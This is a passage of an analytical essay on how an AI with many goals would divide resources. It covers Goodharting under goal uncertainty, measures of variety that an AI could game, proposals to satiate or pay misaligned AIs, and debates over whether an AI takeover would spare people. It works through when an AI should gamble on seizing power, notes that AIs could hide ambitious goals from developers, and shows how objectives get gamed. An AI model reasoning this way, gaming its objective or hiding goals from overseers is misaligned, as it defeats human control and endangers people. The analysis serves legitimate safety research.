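When C gives 6 to each goal, the AI fills the universe with C under both rules, even though it has two goals and the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes neglecting either. When C gives only 4 to each, the AI splits its resources equally between A and B under the logarithmic rule. Under the sum, A, B and any mixture of them score the same, but the slightest difference in the goals' weights would send all the resources to A or all of them to B.

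The switch comes when C gives 5 to each goal, the amount each would get from half the resources. An AI with two goals therefore builds one kind of thing if it can find a design that serves both at more than half strength. With a hundred equally important goals, the design would need to serve each at more than a hundredth of full strength. How hard that is depends on the goals. It is easy to make a small object that is red, round and sweet, but a staple that is also a giant clock would use nearly as much steel as a separate staple and clock.

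The rules can divide resources differently when the goals have unequal weights. Suppose the first goal counts three times as much as the second, and C gives 6 to each. The weighted sum puts everything into A, which leaves the second goal with nothing. The logarithmic rule puts three-eighths of the resources into A and the rest into C, so the second goal still gets 3.75.

The same arithmetic appears in work on AI systems that are unsure what their goal should be, with probabilities acting as the weights. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can stand on a left or right square. ("Goodharting" means pursuing an imperfect measure to an extreme, at the expense of what it was supposed to measure.) One reward rule gives a point for each turn on the left, another gives a point for each turn on the right, and the robot thinks the left-hand rule is 50.1% likely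 to be correct. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

Armstrong points out that a supporter of either rule would have approved of this policy beforehand, even though it looks terrible for a robot that is almost evenly divided between them. Someone who cared only about the right-hand reward, and didn't know which rule would turn out to be more likely, would accept an even chance of getting everything. Moving back and forth would be worse, because the robot would waste turns travelling between the rewards.

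He then adds two compromise squares. One gives 0.7 points a turn under the left-hand rule and 0.5 under the right-hand rule, and the other gives the reverse. The robot expects about 0.6 points a turn on the better compromise square, against 0.501 on the far left, so it goes there and scores under both rules. In another version, each new square gives 1.5 under one rule and minus 0.1 under the other. The robot then picks the square that favours the slightly more likely rule and loses points under the other.

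Armstrong summarizes this with the shape of the *Pareto boundary*, the set of outcomes where the AI can't do better by one goal without doing worse by another. With A and B alone, the boundary is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and a small change in the weights can move the best outcome from one end to the other. A good compromise pushes the middle of the boundary outwards, so an AI that has the right goals in slightly wrong proportions does little harm. This doesn't necessarily make the future more varied, because the outcome in the middle may consist of a single compromise pattern.

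The two rewards in the original story were equally easy to earn, but Armstrong also considers what happens when they aren't. An AI that weighs many possible goals will put most effort into those that are easy to satisfy and reasonably likely, and he suspects that what people really want would be harder to satisfy than most. For example, it is easier to raise a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" than to give people flourishing lives. He thinks that rescaling all the goals to a common range would remove this problem but introduce small distortions of its own.

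### How fast each goal levels off

Most of the goals people have in mind when they object to the paperclip story are not linear in resources. For these goals, a maximizer should keep moving resources to whichever goal would gain most from the next unit, and stop when the next unit would add the same amount to every goal.

If a goal's value is a weight w times the logarithm of the resources x it receives, one more unit adds about w/x. Suppose two goals with weights of 3 and 1 share 1,000 units. If the AI divides them 750 to 250, another unit adds 3/750 = 0.004 to the heavier goal and 1/250 = 0.004 to the lighter one, so the AI would gain nothing by moving resources between them. Logarithmic goals always get shares in proportion to their weights, provided that each has its own pattern and no compromise pattern does better.

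Those shares don't depend on how many resources each object takes to make. If the objects that the lower-weighted goal wants took ten times as many resources, that goal would still get its 250 units and would end up with a tenth as many objects. With linear goals, the same change could leave a goal with nothing. A hundred equally weighted logarithmic goals would each get 1% of the universe, and an AI that had them might build a hundred kinds of thing, each the kind that took the fewest resources while still counting toward its goal.

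Armstrong considers a case where his robot's returns diminish much more slowly. After n turns on a square, another turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. He shows that the robot will then keep going back to both squares forever, unless it is certain of one of the rules.

The robot can keep returning to the weaker goal forever but do so very rarely. Suppose it thinks the left-hand rule is twice as likely as the right-hand one, and ignore the turns it loses by crossing over. It balances the two rewards when the number of turns on the left is about 2.7 times the square of the number on the right. After a million turns on the left, it has spent only about 600 on the right. Some curvature is enough to keep the robot from neglecting the weaker goal completely, but much more is needed to give that goal a fair share.

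Armstrong thinks curvature explains why people find extreme outcomes so alarming. We know that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both, but in the simple models we use to think about AI, the two are equally good.

### Ninety-nine modest goals and one greedy one

Saturating goals level off faster than logarithmic ones. An AI might have 99 saturating goals, each worth 1000(1 − e^−x) points when it receives x units of resources. Each of these goals is worth 632 points after one unit, 865 after two and 950 after three, and never reaches 1,000. The AI also has one linear goal, worth a thousandth of a point per unit. The first unit spent on any of the 99 goals is worth more than half a million times as much as a unit spent on the linear goal.

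After receiving x units, a saturating goal gains points at a rate of 1000e^−x per unit. This rate falls to 0.001, the rate for the linear goal, when e^x is a million, at about x = 13.8. The AI should therefore give each of the 99 saturating goals about 13.8 units, or about 1,368 in all, and spend everything else on the linear goal.

| Units available | Each saturating goal gets | Share of resources for the linear goal | Linear goal's part of the total score |
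|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.1 units | none | none |
| 10,000 | 13.8 units | 86% | under 0.01% |
| 1 million | 13.8 units | 99.86% | about 1% |
| 1 billion | 13.8 units | over 99.999% | about 91% |

If this AI had a thousand units of resources, an observer would see it serving 99 goals well and would see no sign of the linear one. With a million units, the linear goal would take nearly all of the resources but still provide only about 1% of the AI's total score. So an AI could care about many things, most of them far more than paperclips, and still turn almost everything into paperclips.

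Replacing the 99 saturating goals with logarithmic ones of weight 1,000 only delays this. Each would be allocated a million units before the linear goal received any, so together they would get 9.9% of a billion units but less than 0.01% of a trillion. If an AI has any linear goal, every goal whose next unit eventually becomes almost worthless will get a tiny share once resources are large enough. If it has several linear goals, the rest goes to the one that adds the most to the score per unit.

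Even if none of an AI's goals are linear, the one that levels off most slowly can still get nearly all the resources. This answers an objection that people who expect variety could raise, which is that a real AI might have no linear goals, and that Yudkowsky's own formula has none. Suppose the linear goal is replaced with one worth 1000x/(1 + x) points. It has the same ceiling of 1,000 as the others but approaches it more slowly, with 500 points after one unit and 909 after ten. If the AI has a billion units, each of the 99 faster goals gets about 41, and the slow one still gets over 99.999% of the total. The slow goal is within a thousandth of a point of its ceiling after its first million units, so the AI uses the other 999 million to gain less than a thousandth of a point.

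When every important goal is almost fully satisfied, very small preferences determine what happens to the leftover resources. If the AI also gained a trillionth of a point for each extra staple, it would eventually make staples, whereas if it gained that much for each rock it left in place, it might leave most of the universe alone. An AI with no preference about the surplus could do anything with it, and we couldn't predict what from its goals. The AI could also use any amount of spare matter for inspections, defences and extra copies, because it can hardly be certain that it has counted correctly or that nobody will destroy what it has made.

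### Feeding the cheap drives

The same division between modest and greedy goals appears in a 2026 proposal for managing AI systems. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers satisfy an AI's wants when doing so takes few resources, even if they never meant it to have those wants. For instance, an AI might want a high score for its work, which developers can easily give it. They would do so as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining their control. The AI would then have less reason to cheat or rebel to get those scores.

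The post compares such drives to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure they don't have to. But feeding people who are fundamentally opposed to a government gives them more time and energy to organize a rebellion. In Redwood Research's simplified example, 90% of an AI's motives take few resources to satisfy and 10% are ambitious and misaligned. Satisfying the 90% leaves an AI that acts almost as if all its motives were ambitious. If the other 10% were a real wish to help, satisfying the 90% would instead leave that wish to guide the AI's behavior, which is the outcome hoped for in the post.

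The satisfied goals still give the AI a strong reason not to risk getting caught, unless the prize is very large. More resources would barely advance a goal that is near its ceiling, but losing the AI's current resources would set that goal back a long way. Suppose the AI with 99 saturating goals and one linear goal has 1,368 units, enough to keep the 99 satisfied. It could try to seize a much larger amount, but would lose everything if it failed. With a million units at stake, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 99%. With a billion at stake, a chance of about 9% is enough.

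For the proposal to work, developers need to know what would satisfy the AI. The post suggests offering it a real choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among things that are easy to provide, then adjusting the payment until the AI has no preference. In an informal trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. The procedure would not detect an ambitious goal that the AI chose to hide, and according to the post, it probably wouldn't restrain a vastly superhuman AI.

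Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for changing the curve itself by training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. People could then pay a misaligned AI a modest amount not to rebel.

This kind of curvature might make an AI safer, but it would not make what it builds more varied. An AI that valued the square root of its total points would refuse many gambles that an AI that valued the points themselves would accept. But if it had a fixed supply of steel and knew what each gram would earn, it would make only staples, because the plan with the most points also has the largest square root. It would spread resources across several goals only if the curve applied to each goal separately.

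### Where the arithmetic stops working

The limits on the number of patterns rest on the assumption that patterns simply add up, and sometimes they don't. The vitamin C in an orange helps the body absorb the iron in spinach, so the two together provide more usable iron than they would if a person ate them on different days. An AI could handle this by treating the whole meal as one pattern, and the theorem would then allow at most k kinds of meal. (Smith mentions another complication, that some B vitamins supplement one another, so a person needs less of each in the right combination. That doesn't affect the limit of k, because it concerns how to judge the totals, and the rule for judging them can be anything that never penalizes having more.)

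Patterns might also come only in large pieces. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources and can build a project that uses 6 and is worth 66 points, or one that uses 4 and is worth 40. The larger project is worth more per unit, but only one fits, so the AI builds one of each. With 6 million units, it would build a million of the larger project. Indivisibility therefore matters much less when the AI has far more resources than each project needs, but it could matter a great deal if a single project took a whole galaxy.

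Resources also differ from place to place, and moving them takes a lot of resources. An AI might make one thing near a bright star and another in a cold cloud of gas, because each takes the fewest resources to make there. Steel in one place and steel in another count as separate resources in the mathematics, so m increases with the number of places, and so does the limit on patterns. But the AI should treat places that offer the same resources in the same proportions the same way. It could then use a different pattern for each kind of place, and there are probably far fewer kinds than places.

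None of the methods above work for a goal that depends on how everything fits together. If an AI wanted the history of the universe to make one coherent story, the number of points a gram of steel earned would depend on what the rest of the universe contained. The AI could treat the whole universe as a single pattern, but the theorem would then be true and useless, because there would be only one copy. The theorem also fails for a goal that rewards variety directly, since the value of each object depends on how many others like it already exist.

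## When variety is itself one of the goals

The limits on the number of patterns would not apply to an AI that valued variety for its own sake. Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* disputes the idea that any intelligent mind would come to want variety. People who expect a varied future may hold that idea because a mind that never tried anything new would never find anything better, so boredom seems useful whatever the mind's goals are.

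Yudkowsky first points out that human boredom is selective. According to the summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, nobody would want to tire of breathing or thinking. But replaying one level of a video game should bore us, and slightly different pixel shades wouldn't make it a new game. His rough rule is that people want novelty in activities that can still teach them something. Breathing is too basic to vary, and thinking is a single process with endlessly different results.

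He then suggests that boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but that we now want novelty for its own sake, much as people still want sex when they are using birth control. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a cognitive science paper, proposes something similar. Any adaptive organism has to choose between actions with known benefits and new ones that might be better. Information is so important to this choice that organisms may have come to value gathering it for its own sake, and boredom may be a signal that helps them choose.

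A paperclip maximizer would explore too, but only to make more paperclips. Yudkowsky expects it to spend some resources looking for better methods, always use the best one found so far, and search less as the improvements get smaller. Suppose it has N units of resources, testing a design uses one unit, and each design is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 point per unit. If the AI tests n designs, the best is worth n/(n + 1) points per unit on average. Using that design for everything else gives an expected total of (N − n) × n/(n + 1) points, which is highest when n is close to the square root of N. With a million units, the AI should test about a thousand designs and use the other 99.9% to repeat the best one. With a trillion units, testing takes about a millionth of the total.

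This result depends on there being a limit to how good a design can get. If the quality of the best design found kept growing in proportion to the square root of the number of designs tested, the AI should spend a third of its resources on testing, no matter how much it had. Paperclips can't keep improving like that, because at some point removing another atom would leave something that isn't a paperclip. An AI whose goal had no such limit would keep testing new designs for much longer.

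One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that boredom is useful to any efficient optimizer, at least while it has a lot left to explore. Yudkowsky replied that the problem of when to explore does have a mathematical solution, but following it leads to a future we would find boring. He imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over, while unconscious AIs look for a better one.

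### Every human value except novelty

Yudkowsky and Soares reused the point in 2025, in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?" describes a superintelligence that has all the diverse human values except a preference for novelty, and so would repeat the same "best" day forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find it plausible that a superintelligence would care about everything good except novelty. Engineers who could get that far would almost surely be able to keep it from acting until they had finished the job. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that a mind could share most of our desires and still cause a catastrophe because it lacked one.

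Novelty may be harder to remove than the example suggests, because other human values seem to include it. Many people value discovery, and a civilization can discover a law of physics only once. But an AI could count a discovery as real whenever the person making it doesn't already know the answer. Every copy of the best day could then include the same physicist finding the same law for the first time. The second copy would be worth less than the first only under a value that compares one day with another.

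### The cheapest variety that counts

An AI that valued variety would still try to satisfy that goal with as few resources as possible. If it got a point for each distinct object, it could make metal cubes that were identical except for a different 100-bit label stamped on each. That would allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) distinct objects that no person would call varied. If a cube contained a billion atoms and each bit of its label took ten, the label would use a millionth of the material, and one more bit would double the number of possible cubes.

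Entropy, another common measure, depends on how evenly a collection is divided among kinds. Ecologists often convert it into an effective number of kinds. Two equally common kinds score 2, but a 99-to-1 split between them scores only about 1.06, so an AI that maximized entropy would not make 99 staples for every clock. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) lists possible conditions for measures that, like this one, ignore how similar the kinds are. One is that n equally common kinds should score n, so the labelled cubes would again score 1.27 × 10³⁰. Under another, the AI could multiply its score by a thousand by copying a whole ecosystem a thousand times and labelling the species differently in each copy.

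Someone therefore has to decide which objects count as the same kind. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) that there may be more possible objects than anyone could encounter. Measures based on counts or entropy then depend completely on how one groups similar objects.

Two further measures are meant to reflect what the objects are like. One is the average distance between objects, where a larger distance means a greater difference. The other is *description length*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of the collection. The table compares the measures on rows of a million objects, assuming that any two shapes or machines are a distance of 1 apart and that labels don't affect distance.

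| Collection | Distinct items | Effective number of kinds | Average distance | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cubes | 1 | 1 | 0 | One design and a total |
| Cubes numbered in order | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | One design and a rule for counting |
| Cubes with random 100-bit labels | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | One design and about 100 million bits |
| Half cubes, half spheres | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Two designs and a total |
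| A thousand each of a thousand unlike machines | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | A thousand designs |

The first two measures score the numbered cubes a thousand times higher than the machines. Average distance gets this comparison right, but only because of the assumption that labels don't count.

### How distance goes wrong

Measuring variety by the average distance between objects can also reward repetition. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a more even arrangement gives 0.71. An AI that maximized this score might therefore make a handful of extreme kinds of object and copy them, even though its goal was variety. If the score were instead the greatest distance between any two objects, the AI could make two things as different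 as possible and then copy either of them forever.

Some measures of variety work better as targets. If the score is the distance between the two most similar objects, an AI has to keep making the closest pair more different, which spreads out the whole collection. But a single duplicate reduces the score to zero, however varied everything else is, so this measure is useless for comparing most real collections.

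Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three conditions for a good measure of diversity. The score should rise when objects move further apart, rise when something new replaces a duplicate, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the fourteen existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both are *NP-hard* to compute, which means no known method stays practical for large collections. They also kept the number of objects fixed, whereas an AI could choose how many to make. Even meeting sensible conditions may not be enough. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) presents measures that satisfy four reasonable conditions but still give counter-intuitive results, and concludes that a fifth is necessary.

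The same problem arises in conservation. Many people say they want to preserve diversity, and in *On Diversity*, the economist Weitzman (1992) asked what function they should then maximize. He calculated a collection's score from the distances between pairs of its members. Adding a member raises the score by roughly its distance from the most similar existing member, so an identical copy adds nothing.

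Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied this measure of diversity to the world's fifteen species of crane, using genetic distances. If only the Eurasian crane existed, adding the hooded crane would raise the diversity score by 7 units, and adding the black crowned crane would raise it by 336. He warned that people who talk about diversity often mean something else, such as that the whooping crane is beautiful or majestic. Anyone who wanted an AI to value variety could make the same mistake.

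Weitzman's measure handles exact copies well but not enormous numbers of near-copies. The fifteen cranes can't score more than about 6,500 units. If a one-bit difference between labels counted as even a billionth of a unit, the labelled cubes would score at least 10²¹ units. An AI would have good reason to prefer the cubes unless the measure gave labels no weight or ignored differences below some threshold. Weitzman leaves open which distances to use and whether to measure diversity among individuals, species or ecosystems. He invites critics who dislike genetic distance to propose something better.

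### Why noise wins on description length

If variety is measured by description length, cubes numbered in order score low, because a short program can generate the numbers. Random noise scores highest. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, but too few short programs to produce more than a small fraction of them. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. An AI that wanted the longest possible description could therefore fill its memory with the results of coin flips, and would almost certainly get within a few bits of the maximum. A library typed at random would have a longer description than any real library of the same length, because English has regularities that a program can exploit.

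Rewarding surprise has the same weakness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the "Noisy TV" problem, in which a program that seeks out whatever it predicts worst gets stuck watching static. They prefer to reward *compression progress*, which is how much shorter an observer's description of its data becomes as it learns. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) presents curiosity as a desire for data with regularities the observer has not yet discovered. An observer makes no progress on static, which has nothing to teach it, or on a familiar pattern, which it has already learned. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that novelty has to teach us something.

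Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed at a 2009 conference that compression progress would be the best and most moral utility function for an AI, and he expected it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular data with a random key and then reveal the key. A million zeros encrypted with a 256-bit key look like a million bits of noise. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can describe the same data in a few hundred bits, which counts as enormous progress. The AI can repeat this with new keys, and each round would count as a new discovery by its measure even though every round would look the same to a person.

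### What would produce real variety

A goal that resisted these tricks would have to specify what counts as one object, which differences matter and how large a difference must be. If it rewarded learning, it would also have to specify whose learning counted and which discoveries were trivial. When people get bored, they make many of these judgments without noticing, which is why different pixel shades don't satisfy us. An AI could know exactly how people judge sameness and still care about a different standard.

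However, a goal of variety would prevent repetition if it were specified the right way. Suppose objects have 1,000 yes-or-no features that people consider important, and two objects count as different kinds only if they differ in at least 250 of them. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result in coding theory, guarantees that there is a set of more than 10⁵⁶ combinations of features in which any two differ by at least that much. If most of those combinations are physically possible, an AI rewarded for each new kind could use up all its resources without repeating itself.

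But if the value of variety levelled off after the first trillion kinds, a superintelligence that also valued each additional staple equally could still fill the rest of the universe with staples.

### Varied minds as a means to other goals

Even an AI that didn't value variety for its own sake might have a reason to create it. A 2026 essay argues this from the design of computer systems, starting from the fact that paperclips can't defend themselves. A competent paperclip maximizer would know that it might face dangers it had not foreseen, such as natural disasters or rival machines. It would therefore need flexible intelligence to protect its paperclips.

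That intelligence could not all be in one place. Financial firms pay to put their computers next to stock exchanges because even small delays lose them money. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a distant outpost that asked headquarters for instructions could wait up to 200,000 years for a reply. Each region would need a mind that could act alone. Those minds would have different experiences, and adapting each one to local conditions would be more efficient than giving them all every skill. The essay concludes that competent pursuit of many different goals should fill space with diverse intelligences, even though they all share the same final goal.

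The argument gives a maximizer a good reason to build many minds, but a much weaker reason to devote a large share of its resources to them. The essay concedes that this share depends on how much pressure there is to respond quickly to new threats. Suppose a successful attack would destroy all of a region's million units of resources, and each ten units devoted to guards divides the chance of such an attack by about 2.7. If that chance would be 50% without guards, the AI should devote about 108 units to them, or roughly 0.01% of the region. If it would be one in 10,000, the AI should devote 23 units. If it would be one in 100,000 or less, the AI should use all the resources for paperclips.

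Threats would probably decline after the AI had finished expanding, because it would have mapped its territory, defeated or made peace with its rivals, and learned how to deal with most natural dangers. It could never be certain that no surprises remained, so it might keep some guards indefinitely. But it would have a reason to make them alike, since a mind that adapts freely to local conditions may drift away from the goal of making paperclips and become a threat itself. The AI might prefer a billion copies of one well-tested guard, each with its own memories of an uneventful post. The guards would count as varied under a measure that treated those memories as important differences, much as labelled cubes do under the simplest measure.

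Variety would have a better chance if competition continued. Another of Yudkowsky's readers argued that rivals would keep changing one another's environment, so minds would always need to learn and therefore always need boredom. But a maximizer would want to end that competition if it could. If it couldn't, it might need new tactics and new kinds of mind at its borders indefinitely, but it could still fill the safe territory far behind them with paperclips.

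## Whether one goal among many would leave room for people

A universe full of paperclips could still have some people in it, if the AI that made the paperclips also cared about us slightly. This is probably the best reason to hope that an AI with many goals would be less deadly than an AI with one. Only one of the AI's goals has to favour people, who need just a tiny part of what it has. The AI doesn't have to be good, and its future doesn't have to be varied.

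Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. So less than a billionth of one star's output supports almost everything alive here. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so a billionth of them would be at least a hundred stars. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies of that size, a billionth of its resources would be one galaxy, and a trillionth would be a hundred million stars.

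Sparing people might also slow the AI's expansion at first. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that this delay is probably the AI's main loss from sparing people, and that it would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever use. (If the loss were proportional to the delay's share of ten billion years, a full year would lose it one ten-billionth.) Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter, and running their minds on computers would take much less, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people alive in shelters.

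### Kindness as a small preference

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this hope in 2023 in an exchange with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. By kindness he meant caring at least a little about what existing weak creatures want for themselves. Someone who merely liked the look of cows might be happier with improved cow-shaped objects. Christiano thinks people also care slightly about actual cows getting what they want. We kill cows when it helps us do something else, but not for arbitrarily small gains. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist.

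He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than that. Very small amounts of kindness hardly affect how well a mind performs, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove them. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, who are sometimes kind, and to be pleasant to users. Finally, a mind with a messy collection of preferences is more likely to include a kind one, which turns the objection about many drives into an argument for human survival.

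Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, from conflict or rapid industrialization, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. But he objected to people talking as if death were certain. Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to their preferences in precisely the right way. He still expected everyone to die, though he wasn't sure he would put the chance above 90%.

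Redwood Research gives similar odds to Christiano's. It guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. It sees an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they preferred to or because some other power would give them something in return. It also sees a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient. Even with such a motive, the AIs might kill people during the takeover if that helped them win.

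A reader of the post put the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would get this caring from training at only about 1%. He argues convincingly that developers would have to get a lot right to make an AI care about people in a way that survived extreme optimization, and that developers who managed that would probably have prevented the takeover. So we should expect AIs that seize power to be less kind than AIs in general.

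### From slight caring to a slight share

An AI that gives people a billionth of its concern would give them a billionth of its resources if its goals were logarithmic and each needed its own kind of object. But if its goals were linear, people might get nothing.

The same reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills. It gains 10 points for each star it gives to people, but 1,000 for each star it uses itself, so it would never give people more than they needed to stay alive. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, far more than it would gain from using the Solar System. The reader concludes that this AI would slow its expansion to spare us.

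But the AI can get eight billion points from just eight million stars. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and a month's delay loses it the same fraction of those stars as a month is of ten billion years. It would then lose about 800 million stars, which are worth a hundred times as much to it as everyone's lives, so it would wait at most about seven hours for us. A loss can be a tiny fraction of the AI's resources and still be much larger than its concern for people, so "slightly" has to be measured against everything else the AI could gain.

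Yudkowsky compares sparing Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about the same fraction of his $170 billion as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault won't send you the money just because he can afford it. This is a good answer to people who think a superintelligence would leave us alone because the Solar System is big, but a weaker one to Christiano, who supposes that the AI cares. One critic pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. But people and organizations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities. Redwood Research thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want to save us and never act on it.

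### A hundred tries at Shakespeare

Yudkowsky thinks that even a hundred accidental goals would have practically no chance of producing a future full of beings who have fun and care about one another. He compares them to monkeys at typewriters, who have practically no chance of producing Shakespeare whether they make one attempt or a hundred.

If each goal independently has probability p of making room for people, the probability that at least one of n goals does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

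| Chance for each goal | With 100 goals | With a million goals | With a billion goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

The last row is roughly the chance that a monkey typing at random with 26 letters and a space bar produces "to be or not to be" in eighteen keystrokes. If p is that small, Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals hardly matters. If p is one in a million, having a hundred goals still makes little difference, but having a million makes a large one. So his claim depends on p being far smaller than one divided by the number of goals, or on the goals not being independent. Comparing kindness to Shakespeare assumes that p is tiny without giving a separate reason to think so.

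Training on human text might raise p a great deal. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection by imagining monkeys that type letters with the frequencies found in English. They are vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but the chance is still effectively zero. For example, if better typing raised the chance of each correct keystroke from 1 in 27 to 1 in 10, a monkey would be about 58 million times as likely to type the phrase, but would still succeed only once in 10¹⁸ attempts. This shows that a large improvement may not be enough, but it doesn't show how far from kindness an untrained AI would start.

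Christiano's evidence on whether an AI would spare its makers is humanity, the only technological species we know of, which turned out somewhat kind without anyone aiming for it. One could object that every species will find its own quirks and assume they are common. Christiano replies that this would be a fair complaint if he had noticed that humans like art and concluded that AIs would too. But any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would spare it, so he didn't choose the question to fit the answer. We can't tell from one example whether kindness turns up in 5% of minds or 90%, but the example does make one in 10¹⁷ hard to believe, at least for minds that evolved somewhat as ours did.

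AIs don't evolve as humans did, and Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made us kind, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks the length of the list supports his own view, because if many separate things each add a little kindness, another kind of mind will probably have some of its own. The counterargument he found most compelling is that evolution made us kind while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become clever. He thinks this difference matters only if kindness is a handicap in training.

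The table also assumes that the goals are independent, but goals from a single training process probably aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training on human text makes kind goals fairly common, at one in a thousand, and a 90% chance that it leaves them practically impossible. An AI with a hundred goals then has about a 1% chance of including a kind one. With ten thousand goals the chance is about 10%, and with a billion it's still about 10%, because extra goals help only if training can produce kind ones.

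The two men are also trying to predict different outcomes, Yudkowsky whole galaxies of happy beings and Christiano a small allowance for creatures that already exist. The second could be much more likely.

### Ways of caring that go wrong

In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that an AI might pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions or billions of other preferences. They doubt it would, because they think absorbing preferences from every idea one meets is a human quirk. Even if it did, they would call the hope of a decent small future an illusion.

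One reason is that preferences interact. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or give an anaesthetic to animals that insect larvae eat alive. They would be preserving nature with changes, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would want to change them too. The changed humans would be a compromise pattern like the one in the earlier arithmetic. For example, an AI that got one point for each living person and another for anything that admired staples would keep people who admired staples.

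Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. An AI might grant every wish within a small budget, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might satisfy our spiteful desires as well as our loving ones. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

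Christiano thinks ordinary kindness deals with most of this, because someone who is kind tries a different plan if the creatures they want to help hate the first one. He accepts that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way those people considered as bad as murder, but he thinks most people would ask first. Another participant asked why the worst case wasn't leaving the weaker creatures alone. An AI could do that without a perfect theory of what people want.

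Soares doubts that even humans are kind in this sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. He thinks we would do much the same to young aliens, and that an AI would push us towards its own equivalent of friendship. Another reader hated factory farming enough to spend much of their own money on ending it, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Someone else asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness wouldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano found it plausible that an AI would care about us in ways we would hate, and was arguing only against the idea that it wouldn't care at all.

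Much of this disagreement depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between giving human values a low weight and copying only some of them. A city could spend a thousandth of its budget on one excellent school, or it could spend the whole budget on schools that it judged only by attendance and lock their doors to get a perfect score. If an AI had all our values at a low weight, we could hope for something like the excellent school, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect something more like the schools with locked doors.

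### What happens to anything the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). The world has L attributes that people care about, and more of any attribute is always better. Someone gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Because of physical limits, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

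When the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective must be at its minimum, even if the objective includes 999 attributes out of a thousand. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the resources this frees to raise one that is in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the objective. Overall value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The total then falls,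 and if no attribute can go below zero, it ends at about 14, with diversity and well-being both at zero.

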